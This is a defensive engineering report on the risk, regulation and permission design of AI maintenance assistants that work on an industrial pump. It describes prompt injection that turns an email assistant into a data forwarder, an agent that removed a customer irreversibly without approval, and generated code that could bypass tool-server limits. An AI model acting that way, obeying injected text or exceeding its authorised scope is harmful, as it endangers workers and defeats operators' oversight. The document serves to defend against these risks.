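A read-only assistant that has only `search_manual`, `read_trend` and `summarise_history` has no route to the pressure switch, so it is level D as long as the segregation is real. If engineers replaced `read_trend` with a tool that queried the controller directly, heavy traffic could slow the pressure control and the switch might have to act more often, which would make the assistant level C.

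Level D describes the assistant's effect on the safety function and leaves out harm through advice, such as telling someone that a hot bearing is safe to touch. Advice can also affect the safety function. A simple switch's average probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2, where λ is its rate of hidden dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. With λ at 0.01 a year and yearly tests, the probability is 0.005. If the assistant persuades a planner to test every two years instead, it rises to 0.01, and the switch drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. This may be an "indirect impact", which would put the assistant at level C, but the definition doesn't mention effects that pass through a person. A cautious plant would treat it as level C and keep the assistant out of decisions about testing safety equipment.

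**An assistant that can change alarm limits** with `change_alarm_limit` is usually at level C. If it raises P-101's vibration limit and the bearing fails without an alarm, the loss of cooling may set off a safety system elsewhere in the plant. TR 5469 gives this kind of effect, a change in how often a safety system has to act, as its example of level C.

Alarms that a plant's risk analysis relies on deserve stricter treatment. The analysis may depend, for example, on an operator hearing an alarm and shutting a valve within ten minutes. The operator's response is then a risk reduction measure, and the definitions in IEC 61508 include measures that aren't technical. An assistant that changes the alarm limit on its own decides when that protection acts, so there is a good case for A1. Because the same tool changes the limits of these and other alarms, the engineers need a list of the alarms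 that the risk analysis relies on before anyone grants the assistant that tool.

**Able to start the pump.** `start_pump` is also level C. Starting the pump against a closed outlet valve can push the pressure past the limit, and the switch then has to act. If careless starts raise the number of such events from one in ten years to one a year, the expected frequency of an unstopped overpressure rises tenfold, from once in 2,000 years to once in 200 (1 × 0.005 a year), even though the switch is as reliable as before.

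An engineer who read level C as "moderate" would miss the worse hazard, which is an unexpected start while a technician is at the coupling. The usage level doesn't reflect this hazard because the pressure switch is unrelated to it. What an unexpected start could do has to be assessed separately, and the protection has to be something like lockout, which no tool call can undo.

### What the security agencies advise

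CISA's December 2025 guidance is voluntary and, according to its disclaimer, creates no policies and imposes no requirements. But it contains the most direct official statement on the subject: AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". The agencies explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that a hallucination would give operators false information.

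The guidance doesn't define a safety decision. Deciding whether to trip the pump on high pressure is clearly one. Starting the pump after a repair ought to count too, because whoever starts it assumes that nobody is touching the machine, though most people wouldn't list `start_pump` as a safety tool. Without a definition, a plant could comply with the wording and still let a model start motors.

The guidance's distinction between passive and active AI is more useful in practice. Passive systems make recommendations, which operators can put through their existing change procedures. Active systems directly influence control, and CISA urges caution with them because a problem can escalate before operators notice. The guidance also advises plants to limit active control without a human in the loop. The read-only assistant is passive, while the one that can start the pump is active, even if it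 runs at Purdue levels 4 and 5, where the agencies place most language models. An assistant that changes alarm limits doesn't fit either description well, because it doesn't control the pump but does remove a warning.

The guidance's worked example shows how easily a passive system can look harmless. In it, an organisation wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The risk entry lists only the premature replacement of equipment. The example does call for reliable detection, but the risk entry omits a missed failure, which could wreck the generator with people nearby.

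Five months later, several of the same agencies published advice on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. The guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. It recommends phased deployment, expanding access and autonomy as operators learn the system's limits. It also asks developers to ensure that an agent approved for low-risk tasks can't move on to riskier ones by itself.

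The May guidance covers IT environments and refers readers to the December document for the governance of AI in OT. A maintenance assistant often spans both, with its harness on the business network and its tools in the plant. The May guidance would rule out `start_pump`, since starting heavy machinery isn't low-risk, while the December document would allow it with caution and a person in the loop. The stricter May guidance is the better one to follow here, because an agent's unpredictability has the same causes when its requests reach a motor.

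In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice after an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The damage was small, but a maintenance assistant that has to get a pump running by Friday could take the same kind of shortcut.

### The position in the European Union

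EU law can turn such advice into duties. The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight and record-keeping, among other things, for "high-risk" systems. An industrial assistant can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by EU product law, such as a machine. It can also be high-risk if it falls under the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. P-101 would probably fall outside that list in an ordinary factory, but perhaps not at a power station.

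Both routes depend on the definition of a safety component, which the EU has just narrowed. As adopted in 2024, the Act covered any component that fulfilled a safety function or whose failure would endanger health and safety. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends that definition. Its seventh recital explains that a system fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems used solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or automation don't qualify.

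On that wording, the read-only assistant is excluded as user assistance. The version that can start the pump may well be excluded too, if its provider intends it solely for automation, even though it is the one that could crush a hand. The alarm version could be excluded or included, depending on its stated purpose. It is a convenience if the vendor sells it to cut down nuisance alarms, but it has a safety function if the vendor sells it to keep dangerous faults from going unnoticed. A plant that builds its own assistant is normally the provider, so its engineers' statement of purpose would carry legal weight.

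There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this reading. A recital guides interpretation but isn't a rule. The European Parliament summarises the narrowed definition as covering only systems likely to have a negative effect, which sounds closer to a test of consequences. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, also advised that realistic failure modes can make a system high-risk, whatever its stated purpose, though it wrote this when the amendments were agreed but not yet law. It may take guidance or a court case to settle whether failure modes will count for as much under the final text. A provider of `start_pump` who relied on the word "automation" would be taking a legal risk as well as a physical one.

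The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk obligations, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Freshfields explains that the technical standards providers need weren't going to be ready in time.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus is in force |
| January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, begins to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure |
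| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including machinery |

The new Article 6(1a), which is part of the narrowing, applies only from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

The technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) obliges the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for such AI to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, concludes that the Machinery Regulation will become the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The AI Act will still decide which systems are high-risk. Unless the Commission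 acts quickly, manufacturers will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation from January without knowing what it will require of their AI.

### One assistant, several classifications

Nuclear and aviation regulators have their own scales for how people and machines share decisions. The scale in NUREG-2261, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 AI plan, runs from insight, where the machine assists human decisions, through collaboration and operation to full autonomy. At the operation level, the machine decides and a person supervises. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has three main levels: assistance to humans, teaming between humans and AI, and advanced automation. The read-only assistant would be at the lowest working level of both scales. The version that can start the pump would rank low if a technician decides on every start and high if the model decides for itself,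 even though the tool and the motor are the same.

The other schemes divide the three versions like this:

| Scheme | Read-only | Can change alarm limits | Can start the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Level D, if segregated | Level C, or arguably A1 | Level C |
| December 2025 guidance | Passive | Unclear | Active |
| May 2026 guidance on agents | Probably acceptable | Doubtful | Not acceptable |
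| EU safety component, on the recital's wording | No | Depends on the stated purpose | Probably not, if solely for automation |

The sources disagree most over `start_pump`. The agencies look at what the assistant does to equipment, so they treat this version as the most serious of the three. The EU recital was meant to stop high-risk duties from spreading to every AI feature in a regulated product. It looks at what the provider is trying to achieve, and starting a pump isn't an attempt to protect anyone. TR 5469 ranks the pump-starting assistant in the middle because it considers only the effect on a safety function.

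The order can also reverse. Suppose a vendor sells a read-only assistant that monitors gas readings and tells workers when to leave the pump house. It would count as passive under the December guidance because it can't change any settings. Under the EU recital it looks like a safety component, because its purpose is to protect people. If the plant's risk analysis relies on the warning, TR 5469 places the model inside a safety function, at A1, where a Class III technology has no accepted route to approval. The law and the engineering report classify this assistant more accurately, since people could die if it failed to warn them.

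The schemes also differ in what happens when someone adds a tool. If P-101's engineers give their read-only assistant `start_pump`, it immediately goes from passive to active and from level D to level C. Its stated purpose and the paperwork for its legal classification may still read "assistance for maintenance staff" until someone revises them.

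## How wrong advice can cause harm without any command

No tool call can remove the padlock from P-101's disconnector. But a technician has to know what to lock before opening the pump, and if that knowledge comes from an assistant, a wrong answer can defeat the lockout without any command. The view that a read-only assistant is harmless overlooks this. It depends on two premises:

1. A read-only assistant can't change equipment.
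2. Something that can't change equipment can't cause physical harm.

The P-101 assistant cannot command equipment if it has only `search_manual`, `read_trend` and `summarise_history`, and the trends come from the historian. Its advice can still cause harm, because a machine that nobody has altered can injure someone who opens it believing it is safe.

### A missing valve at P-101

Suppose P-101 shares its outlet pipe with a second pump, P-102. When P-101 stops, P-102 keeps the shared pipe at about 4.6 bar, and a leaking non-return valve can let that pressure back into P-101's casing. The site's isolation procedure therefore lists three energy sources:

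| Energy source | How to isolate it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity to the motor | Open and lock the disconnector | Test for voltage at the motor |
| Water from the suction pipe | Close and lock the suction valve | Open the casing drain and see that the flow stops |
| Water from the shared outlet pipe | Close and lock the outlet valve | Same drain |

A technician replacing a pump's seal asks the assistant how to isolate the pump. The retrieval software has split the procedure into passages, and the one covering the outlet valve and the drain scores just too low to reach the model. The assistant's summary is correct about the disconnector, the voltage test and the suction valve, but it omits the outlet valve and the drain. The technician follows it, finds no voltage and starts to unbolt a cover 20 centimetres across. At 4.6 bar, the water pushes on that cover with about 14,000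 newtons, roughly the weight of one and a half tonnes.

The omission from the assistant's summary contributed to the injury, because the same technician would have locked the outlet valve if the summary had been complete. "Safety-relevant" requires only that contribution. A defender of the second premise could reply that the technician caused the accident, since the assistant only supplied text. Only the technician acted, and the assistant's action authority stops at a human decision, but an injury can still follow from that decision.

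The read-only assistant is still less dangerous than the same assistant with `start_pump` added, because it has fewer ways to cause harm and a person has a chance to notice each mistake. But that chance depends on what the person can see, and nothing in the summary indicates that a valve is missing from it. The mistake may also recur, since any technician who asks a similar question may get an answer based on the same incomplete passages.

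### What lockout requires

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), which dates from 1989, covers servicing and maintenance where a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy and hurt someone. Lockout means putting a lock on an energy isolating device, a mechanical device that physically blocks energy, such as a disconnect switch or a pipe valve. Tagout uses a warning tag instead, which doesn't hold anything in place. OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags can create a false sense of security.

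The work has to follow a fixed order:

1. The authorised employee, the person who will apply the locks, learns what kinds of energy the machine contains, how much, and how to control them.
2. Someone shuts the machine down in an orderly way.
3. Someone operates every isolating device needed to cut the machine off from its energy sources.
4. The authorised employee attaches a lock or tag to each device.
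5. Someone releases or restrains any stored energy.
6. The authorised employee verifies the isolation before starting work.

The incomplete summary causes a failure at step 3, and step 6 doesn't catch it because the technician checks only the sources in the summary. A small change of wording can do similar damage, for example if an assistant shortens "test for voltage" to "try to start it". OSHA's *Typical Minimal Lockout Procedure*, a sample for employers to adapt, allows a technician to verify isolation by pressing the start button once nobody is exposed. At P-101, that test can't show whether the motor is isolated after the suction valve is closed, because an interlock then blocks a start even if the motor has power.

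Another unsafe shortcut is to treat a stopped machine as isolated. OSHA excludes push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices from its definition of an energy isolating device. The stop button on P-101 sends a signal to the controller, which opens an electrically operated switch in the motor's supply. Power remains on the supply side of that switch. Another operator, a program fault or a later command can close the switch again, or its contacts may have welded together, so that it never opened. In the OSHA sample, pressing stop is step 3 of 8, before isolation, locks, the release of stored energy and verification. *Power buttons not energy isolating devices*, from the safety guidance publisher J. J. Keller, applies the exclusion to power switches and emergency stops.

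The case for relaxing this rule is serious. OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019), a request for information about possible changes, accepted that modern control circuits may be at least as safe as isolating devices in some circumstances. It described a permanent exemption that OSHA granted Nucor Steel Connecticut in 2016. Workers there grind the rolls on a mill stand while protected by monitored safety relays and a trapped key, and only the person with the key can restart the machine. OSHA examined the whole system, including what would happen if relay contacts welded or somebody tried to bypass it, and concluded that it was as effective as full lockout for that one task.

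A language model could easily misuse the exemption. A search for "safety relay instead of lockout" could well retrieve it, and the model's summary could omit its conditions. P-101's stop button has no trapped key, and nobody has assessed it as a substitute for a lock.

### How accurate the advice is

A general-purpose model with no access to plant documents gives poor advice on specific machines. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Predictive Maintenance*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Wang and Liu (2025) tested several assistants on 12 faults in computer-controlled machine tools. Experienced technicians scored the answers from 0 to 10 for relevance, technical accuracy, clarity and completeness. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.58 on its own, 7.13 with retrieval from manuals, and 7.46 when event logs were added. The best version also used a knowledge graph, a network of linked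 facts about components, faults and repairs. The thesis gives its average as 9.21, although the 12 individual scores average about 9.1.

This is good evidence that documents help, but weaker evidence about performance in a factory. The event logs came from a simulation, and a language model turned them into realistic technician notes. Twelve faults are also too few to reveal an error that occurs once in a hundred answers.

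The technicians gave 9 out of 10 to the best system's answer about a turret, the part that holds the cutting tools, which had failed to unclamp. In the thesis's summary of that answer, the first action is to force the turret to unclamp through a maintenance override to recover production. The summary has no step for keeping people clear or isolating the machine.

Forcing the turret may be a reasonable repair, and some repairs need power. OSHA prescribes a different sequence for those: clearing away the tools, moving people out of the area, removing the locks, energising the machine for the test, then isolating it again before continuing. Whether the override is safe depends on those surrounding steps. Safety was not one of the four scoring criteria, so an answer could get a high mark for its diagnosis while leaving out the steps that protect the technician's hands.

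Hitachi has tried to improve diagnosis by giving its agent the machine's design. According to Moriyama (2026), a science writer who condensed an article from Hitachi's own research series, the agent uses piping and electrical drawings in the form of a knowledge graph, then applies STAMP/CAST, a method for analyzing accidents in complex systems. This is meant to help with new faults that match no case in old work orders. The agent answers in about ten seconds and names the specific parts that may have failed.

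In a joint trial that Hitachi and the air-conditioning manufacturer Daikin began in April 2025, Hitachi's agent identified the cause of a fault more than 90% of the time, compared with 67% for a general-purpose AI. Moriyama also reports that Daikin's skilled maintenance staff judged the agent at least as good as an ordinary maintenance engineer.

The accuracy figures come from a company with a product to sell, and the article doesn't give the number of faults, so we can't tell how precise the figures are. If the agent had diagnosed 27 of 30 faults correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 73% to 98%. Even at 90%, one diagnosis in ten is wrong, and a wrong diagnosis can lead someone to open the wrong part of a machine.

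### Supported statements and wrong conclusions

O'Donncha and colleagues use a different safeguard in IBM's Condition Insight Agent. Ordinary software turns work orders, meter readings, alerts and known failure modes into a structured summary, and the model may use only that summary to classify the equipment as normal, needing attention or lacking enough data. Separate software also classifies the equipment, using fixed rules, and the developers use disagreements between the two to find errors in the model's reasoning and improve its instructions. The team evaluated the agent across about 1,500 pieces of equipment at 14 sites.

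The effects of the structured summary and of more detailed instructions were quite separate:

| What the model received | Statements without support in the evidence | Agreement with the rules on overall condition |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records, simple instructions | 21.4% | 68% |
| Structured summary, simple instructions | 0.3% | 70% |
| Structured summary, instructions containing the rules | 0.8% | 91% |

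In the middle row, almost every statement had support, yet the model's overall verdict differed from the rules for 30% of the equipment. An assistant can therefore report P-101's vibration, age and repair history correctly and still reach the wrong verdict on the pump, and checking each sentence against its source wouldn't reveal the error.

Both measures can also miss errors about the real machine. Other language models judged whether the evidence supported each statement, but they could see only the structured summary. If someone had forgotten to record last week's bearing repair, a statement that the bearing was original would count as supported. Agreement with the rules also doesn't show whether the equipment later failed or kept running. The best configuration in the table produced 3.3 insights per item on average, so even an unsupported rate of 0.8% would mean about 40 unsupported insights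 in one pass over 1,500 items.

Five of the same researchers also helped create AssetOpsBench, a 2025 benchmark for agents that automate industrial operations and maintenance. A plant comparing models on any such benchmark should look separately at the questions where a wrong answer could injure someone, because an average score can hide wrong answers to those questions.

Language-model assistants are known to be weak with numbers. For their Lund University thesis, *From Base Model to Maintenance Agent*, Bengtsson and Nilsson (2026) worked with the steelmaker SSAB to build several maintenance assistants on GPT-4.1. Combining document retrieval with limited web search and direct uploads worked best. Assistants that retrieved figures from a simulated maintenance database did poorly, and Bengtsson and Nilsson concluded that their retrieval method wasn't adequate for reliable numerical reasoning.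 GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer numerical mistakes.

### Drawings, gauges and photographs

Drawings can introduce errors before any diagnosis begins. At the time of Moriyama's article, people read the drawings for Hitachi's agent and entered the parts and connections as structured data, though Hitachi hopes to automate this. If a person or the software misses the line between P-101 and P-102, the graph will leave out that connection, and every isolation plan based on it will lack the outlet valve, even if the agent reasons correctly. A drawing that predates the connection would cause the same omission even if it were read perfectly.

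A small error in reading a gauge can be dangerous. Suppose the technician photographs a pressure gauge with a scale from 0 to 10 bar and asks whether the casing is empty. The needle is at 0.3, and the assistant reads it as zero. An error of 3% of the scale would hardly matter for a trend chart, but 0.3 bar pushes on the 20-centimetre cover with more than 900 newtons, about the weight of a heavy adult. The gauge might also be on the far side of a closed valve, in which case even an exact reading gives no information about the casing.

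A photograph also records only one moment, so it can't show whether pressure has built up since. OSHA requires verification to continue during the work if stored energy could build up again to a dangerous level, as it could behind a leaking outlet valve. Leaving the drain open gives better evidence, because the technician can see water if the valve leaks.

### Would the technician notice?

People sometimes give automated advice more weight than it deserves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. This can weaken the usual safeguard, which is to have a person check the advice. The person may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook something because the system didn't mention it, as with the missing outlet valve.

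If an assistant is wrong in a fraction *e* of its answers and people catch a fraction *c* of those errors, then a fraction *e*(1 − *c*) of all answers are uncaught errors. The error rates in the following example come from the Daikin trial, but the catch rates are invented. An assistant that is wrong 33% of the time might make technicians so suspicious that they catch 80% of its errors, leaving 6.6 uncaught per 100 answers. One that is wrong 10% of the time might earn enough trust that they catch only 30%, leaving 7. The more accurate assistant would then be no safer. Real catch rates might fall less than this as accuracy improves, or not at all, but a plant can't work out the benefit of a better assistant from accuracy alone.

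The evaluations provide little evidence about *c*. Wang and Liu asked technicians to score answers, so the technicians were looking for faults, which is a different task from repairing a machine while production is stopped. O'Donncha and colleagues report that practitioners sometimes overrode the Condition Insight Agent, mostly because of local knowledge or planned changes. The practitioners therefore didn't accept everything, but the overrides don't show how many errors they missed. A trial could measure *c* by planting known errors in an assistant's answers and counting how often technicians act on them, on a training rig where nobody can get hurt.

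Some advice also determines what people check. The Condition Insight Agent helps staff decide which equipment to review. If it wrongly classified P-101 as normal, the pump might drop down the list, and nobody would open the summary that contained the mistake. However, the agent takes 15 to 30 seconds per item, while practitioners estimated that a manual review takes 20 to 30 minutes, so without the agent staff could regularly review only a small part of the equipment. A plant that had never looked at P-101 might be safer with an imperfect ranking than with none.

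O'Donncha and colleagues consider human validation essential, but a reviewer who retrieved every record again would use up most of the 20 minutes the agent had saved. A quick look is acceptable when deciding which pump to inspect next week, but not when deciding whether a pump is safe to open today.

A human check works when the checker has independent information, enough time and a reason to use both. Lockout provides these if people follow it. The OSHA sample tells the authorised employee to consult the company procedure for the machine's energy sources, and a technician who did so at P-101 would find the outlet valve. The accident therefore happens only if the assistant leaves something out and the technician also skips the procedure. But these failures aren't independent, because a convenient summary gives the technician a reason not to open the procedure.

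### Paper manuals have errors too

A fair assessment would compare the assistant with what technicians use now. Paper manuals go out of date and lose pages, and a procedure written before someone connected P-102 could omit the same outlet valve. An assistant might find the current revision when the workshop binder holds an old one. Where technicians would otherwise guess or rely on a colleague's memory, a well-built assistant could easily reduce accidents.

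For isolation steps the comparison is less favourable, because a written procedure has the same text for every reader, so one person can correct an error for everyone. OSHA requires an authorised employee other than those using the procedure to inspect each energy control procedure at least once a year. The inspection must correct any deviations or inadequacies, and the employer must certify it with the date, the machine and the people involved.

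A generated summary has no equivalent to the procedure's yearly inspection. The model may word the summary differently for the next technician, or receive different passages, so checking one summary doesn't verify the next. A summary also repeats any error in the procedure and can add new ones. An assistant that finds the approved procedure and displays it unchanged avoids the added errors and keeps the benefit of the yearly inspection.

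### Making wrong advice easier to catch

Citations help technicians verify the claims in an answer. If the assistant gives a vibration limit of 4.5 millimetres per second and links to the page, a technician can check the number in a few seconds. Wang and Liu found that their assistants cited all their manual sources correctly, which made the answers easier to check. But if the assistant leaves a valve out of a list, the technician has no citation to follow for it, and correct links for the other items can make the list look thorough.

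For isolation, therefore, the harness should show the full original procedure. Ordinary software can look it up by equipment number and revision, without relying on similarity scores, and display every page without passing it through the model. The assistant can still explain an unfamiliar term or translate a sentence beside the original. If the software finds no current procedure for P-101, it should report that and direct the technician to the person responsible rather than show a similar pump's procedure, which may list different valves.

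The assistant should also refuse to write its own isolation steps or to confirm that equipment is safe to open. A filter for words such as "lockout" would miss many relevant requests. For example, "How do I change the seal on P-101?" doesn't mention isolation, but a helpful answer begins with it. The harness should instead put the full isolation procedure first whenever an answer describes hands-on work on a machine. If a refusal gives a technician nothing useful, they may ask a general chatbot on their phone, which doesn't have the site's procedures. Opening the right document as part of the refusal makes that less likely.

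Plants that still use summaries can apply IBM's idea of a fixed check. Engineers keep a list of P-101's three isolation points, and software compares each answer with it. If an answer omits a point, the software withholds it from the technician. This catches the omission in the example only if the list is complete, so someone has to walk along the pipes and check the list against the real pump whenever the plant changes.

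## Permission scope and where it is enforced

Comparing an assistant's answer with P-101's list of isolation points catches one kind of bad advice, but the technician can still act on something else. Tool calls are easier to control because engineers can decide beforehand which calls to allow and use software or hardware to block the rest.

A permission scope records the data, devices, operations, value ranges and times that the assistant's credentials allow. It has no effect until something enforces it, and a limit enforced at one point between the model and the equipment may be easy to bypass at another.

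### Writing a scope for P-101

"The assistant may adjust the pump" gives software nothing to check. Suppose the engineers decide that the assistant may read measurements and, at an operator's request, change the discharge-pressure setpoint. Their scope needs seven fields:

| Field | Reading measurements | Changing the setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The assistant's own account, for any logged-in member of the maintenance staff | The same account, for a logged-in operator only |
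| Device | P-101, through the historian | P-101's controller |
| Variable | Vibration, discharge pressure, motor current | Discharge-pressure setpoint |
| Operation | Read | Write |
| Value range | The past 90 days | 4.0 to 5.0 bar, and no more than 0.2 bar from the present setpoint |
| Rate | 30 requests a minute | One change an hour |
| Time window | Any time | 08:00 to 16:00 on weekdays, until 31 December |

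Anything outside the table is forbidden. `start_pump` and `change_alarm_limit` have no column, so the assistant can't use them.

The step and rate limits stop the assistant from swinging the pressure between 4.0 and 5.0 bar every few seconds, which the range limit alone would allow. If s is the largest step and T the shortest time between changes, moving the setpoint from p₀ to p₁ takes n = |p₁ − p₀| / s changes, rounded up, and at least (n − 1)T from the first change to the last. Going from 4.6 to 5.0 bar takes two changes at least an hour apart. Crossing the full range takes five changes and at least four hours, which gives the operators time to ask what is happening.

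Some limits depend on the state of the plant. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes forbidden combinations of instrument states among the limits that control software should enforce. For P-101, the engineers add a rule that nobody may change the setpoint through the assistant while the pump has an active alarm.

Recording calls need value ranges too. At the plant where a priority 1 work order automatically stops the pump, a scope for `submit_work_order` should allow only priority 2 and below.

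### Least privilege and excessive agency

Leaving out `start_pump` follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give a person or program only the rights that their task requires. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes the usual ways in which language-model systems break it. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, uses "excessive agency" for the weakness that lets a model's wrong or manipulated output do damage, whatever caused the output. It names three root causes:

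- Excessive functionality means that a tool can do more than the job needs. A developer wants an assistant to read documents, for example, and picks an extension that can also modify and delete them. Tools left over from a trial count as well.
- Excessive permissions means that the account behind a tool has too many rights, such as a data-reading tool that logs in to a database with an account that can also delete records.
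- Excessive autonomy means that the system carries out a high-impact action without anyone confirming it.

In OWASP's example, an assistant summarises a person's email. A malicious message gets it to search the mailbox for sensitive information and forward that to an attacker. A tool that can only read mail, a read-only login, and a rule that the user presses "send" would each have prevented this.

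If a plant can at first restrict only the tool's functions or its account's permissions, it should probably start with the permissions. Removing the delete function from a historian tool doesn't remove the account's permission to delete data, so a programming error or a free-form query might still cause a deletion. Once the historian itself refuses deletions from that account, such errors in the tool matter much less.

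Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the new edition of OWASP's risk list, published in August (OWASP, 2026), according to the security company ReversingLabs. Practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and incident records for one quarter, so the rise reflects expert worry more than recorded incidents. The new edition's main advice is to assume that someone will fool the model, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when that happens.

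Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, worries that readers will respond by adding gates and approval steps. He told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it afresh on each run, and that quick detection and correction of failures would work better. He is right about the behaviour, but a permission scope lists effects. Software can check that a setpoint of 4.8 bar is within P-101's range whether the model arrived at it by sound reasoning or by misreading a table. For some actions, such as starting a pump while someone is working on it, correcting the failure afterwards is also too late.

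### Borrowed rights

Suppose P-101's tool server logs in to the supervisory system as `engineering`, an account that the whole department shares. A contractor who is only allowed to view trends asks the assistant to lower the pressure to 4.2 bar. The supervisory system accepts the change because `engineering` has the right to make it. The contractor has changed a setpoint without permission, and the system records only the shared account's name.

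Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. OWASP treats a shared high-privilege account as a case of excessive permissions. It recommends that the systems behind the tools carry out each action in the context of the user who requested it, with the fewest rights the action needs.

Passing on all of the user's rights causes a different problem. A senior engineer may have permission to change every controller on the site. An assistant that inherits those rights could change any of them by mistake, or through prompt injection, where the model treats text in a document as an instruction. The safer rule is to allow only what the user and the assistant may both do:

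allowed = U ∩ A

Here U is the set of actions permitted to the user and A is the assistant's own scope. The contractor can therefore only read trends. If the site has also registered the senior engineer as an operator, that engineer gets only the seven-field scope above, despite having far wider rights at an ordinary screen.

The rule requires the harness to pass on a user identity that the tool server can verify. A name typed into the conversation is not enough, since anyone can type "I'm the shift supervisor". The rule also leaves a gap for unattended runs, such as a vibration check at three in the morning. These runs have no user, so U is empty, and the plant should give them their own short read-only list.

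The assistant needs its own account as well as the user's name. CISA and its partner agencies advise plants to record an AI identity separate from ordinary machine and user identifiers. Engineers can then disable the assistant without locking out the people who use it.

### Six places for a limit

A setpoint request from the model passes through several programs before it affects the pump, and the engineers can enforce a limit in any of them.

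| Place | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Many unsuitable requests, by making the model less likely to produce them | Any request that the model produces anyway |
| Harness | Tools that this user may not use, and calls without a required approval | Scripts and other programs that don't go through this harness |
| Tool server | Values, steps and rates outside the scope | Programs that reach the controller by another route |
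| Gateway | Requests for devices, variables or operations that aren't on its list | Unwise requests that the list permits, and commands from inside the control network |
| Controller | Out-of-range setpoints from any source, including an operator's screen | Legal values at a bad moment |
| Interlock | Actions under conditions that its designers foresaw | Everything they didn't foresee |

The prompt is the only one of these that doesn't enforce anything. Suppose the standing instructions for P-101 include "Never set the discharge pressure outside 4.0 to 5.0 bar." That sentence is part of the model's input and makes a request for 6.5 bar less likely, but no program checks the request against it. If the model produces the request anyway, the harness receives a well-formed tool call like any other. Du and colleagues advise treating an agent that controls instruments as a fallible operator, because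 the model may misinterpret or misapply its instructions.

Small failure rates also add up. If a model broke the rule in one in 10,000 requests and the site's assistants handled 200 requests a day, the site could expect about seven violations a year. In September 2026, Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

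Instructions are still worth writing because they spare technicians repeated refused calls and help the model explain why it won't request 6.5 bar.

A harness can enforce limits, but developers can easily assume that another program does so. BAIT MCP is a tool server for experiment stations at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois. Its tool for changing a device acts as soon as a client calls it. Du and colleagues explain that the server has no approval step by design, because they think approval belongs in the harness, where the operator is. The arrangement is sensible, but a harness without an approval step would move hardware with no review. Plant staff can test whether their tool server enforces limits itself by sending it a call directly, without the harness.

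Code execution can also bypass the tool server's limits. If the model can run programs on a computer with a route to P-101's controller, a program could connect to the controller directly without calling `write_setpoint`. Du and colleagues recommend running such code under an account without special rights, in an environment that limits it to selected files and approved network services. Passwords should stay inside the tool that uses them, where the generated code can't read them.

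Checks closer to the pump cover requests from more sources but have less information. The harness has the user's name and the conversation, while the controller may receive only a number and an address. It therefore makes sense to check identity and approval in the harness and tool server, and the device, variable, operation and rate in the gateway. The check on values is worth repeating in the controller, where it also applies to an operator who types 48 for 4.8.

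### A gateway that starts read-only

The Advanced Photon Source runs its instruments with EPICS, a control system common at large research facilities. EPICS gives each measurement or setting a named channel, called a process variable. Du and colleagues recommend placing a dedicated gateway between this control system and the computer that hosts the agent. The gateway exposes a chosen subset of channels, which are read-only by default. Engineers grant write access only to the channels that a particular workflow needs.

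Applied to P-101, the gateway would handle a request like this:

1. The tool server sends the request to the gateway, because it has no network route to the controller.
2. The gateway looks up the channel. If the channel isn't on the list, the request ends there.
3. If the request is a read, the gateway forwards it and returns the value.
4. If it is a write, the gateway forwards it only if that channel has a write grant. At first no channel has one. Later the engineers add the discharge-pressure setpoint.

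The gateway is a separate program, so changing the harness, installing another tool server or running a script that opens its own connection doesn't expand the list. Du and colleagues therefore consider it the most robust place to enforce the boundary between reading and writing, with checks in the tools as a second layer. A gateway reserved for agents can also record and slow down their traffic without affecting the operators' screens.

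The list works only if the gateway is the only route to the controller. If the assistant's computer has a second network card, or a forgotten firewall rule lets it reach the controller directly, commands can bypass the list. The paper argues for the design from engineering experience and doesn't report any attempt to break through it.

Permission to write to a channel also doesn't limit the value a program can write. Du and colleagues put limits on movement, speed and command rate in the firmware or control software where possible, and otherwise in ordinary tool code. Osprey, a platform for running agents on particle accelerators, checks each write against a list of permitted channels and the limits for that channel. A plant could put both checks in its gateway, if the gateway it buys can read the values.

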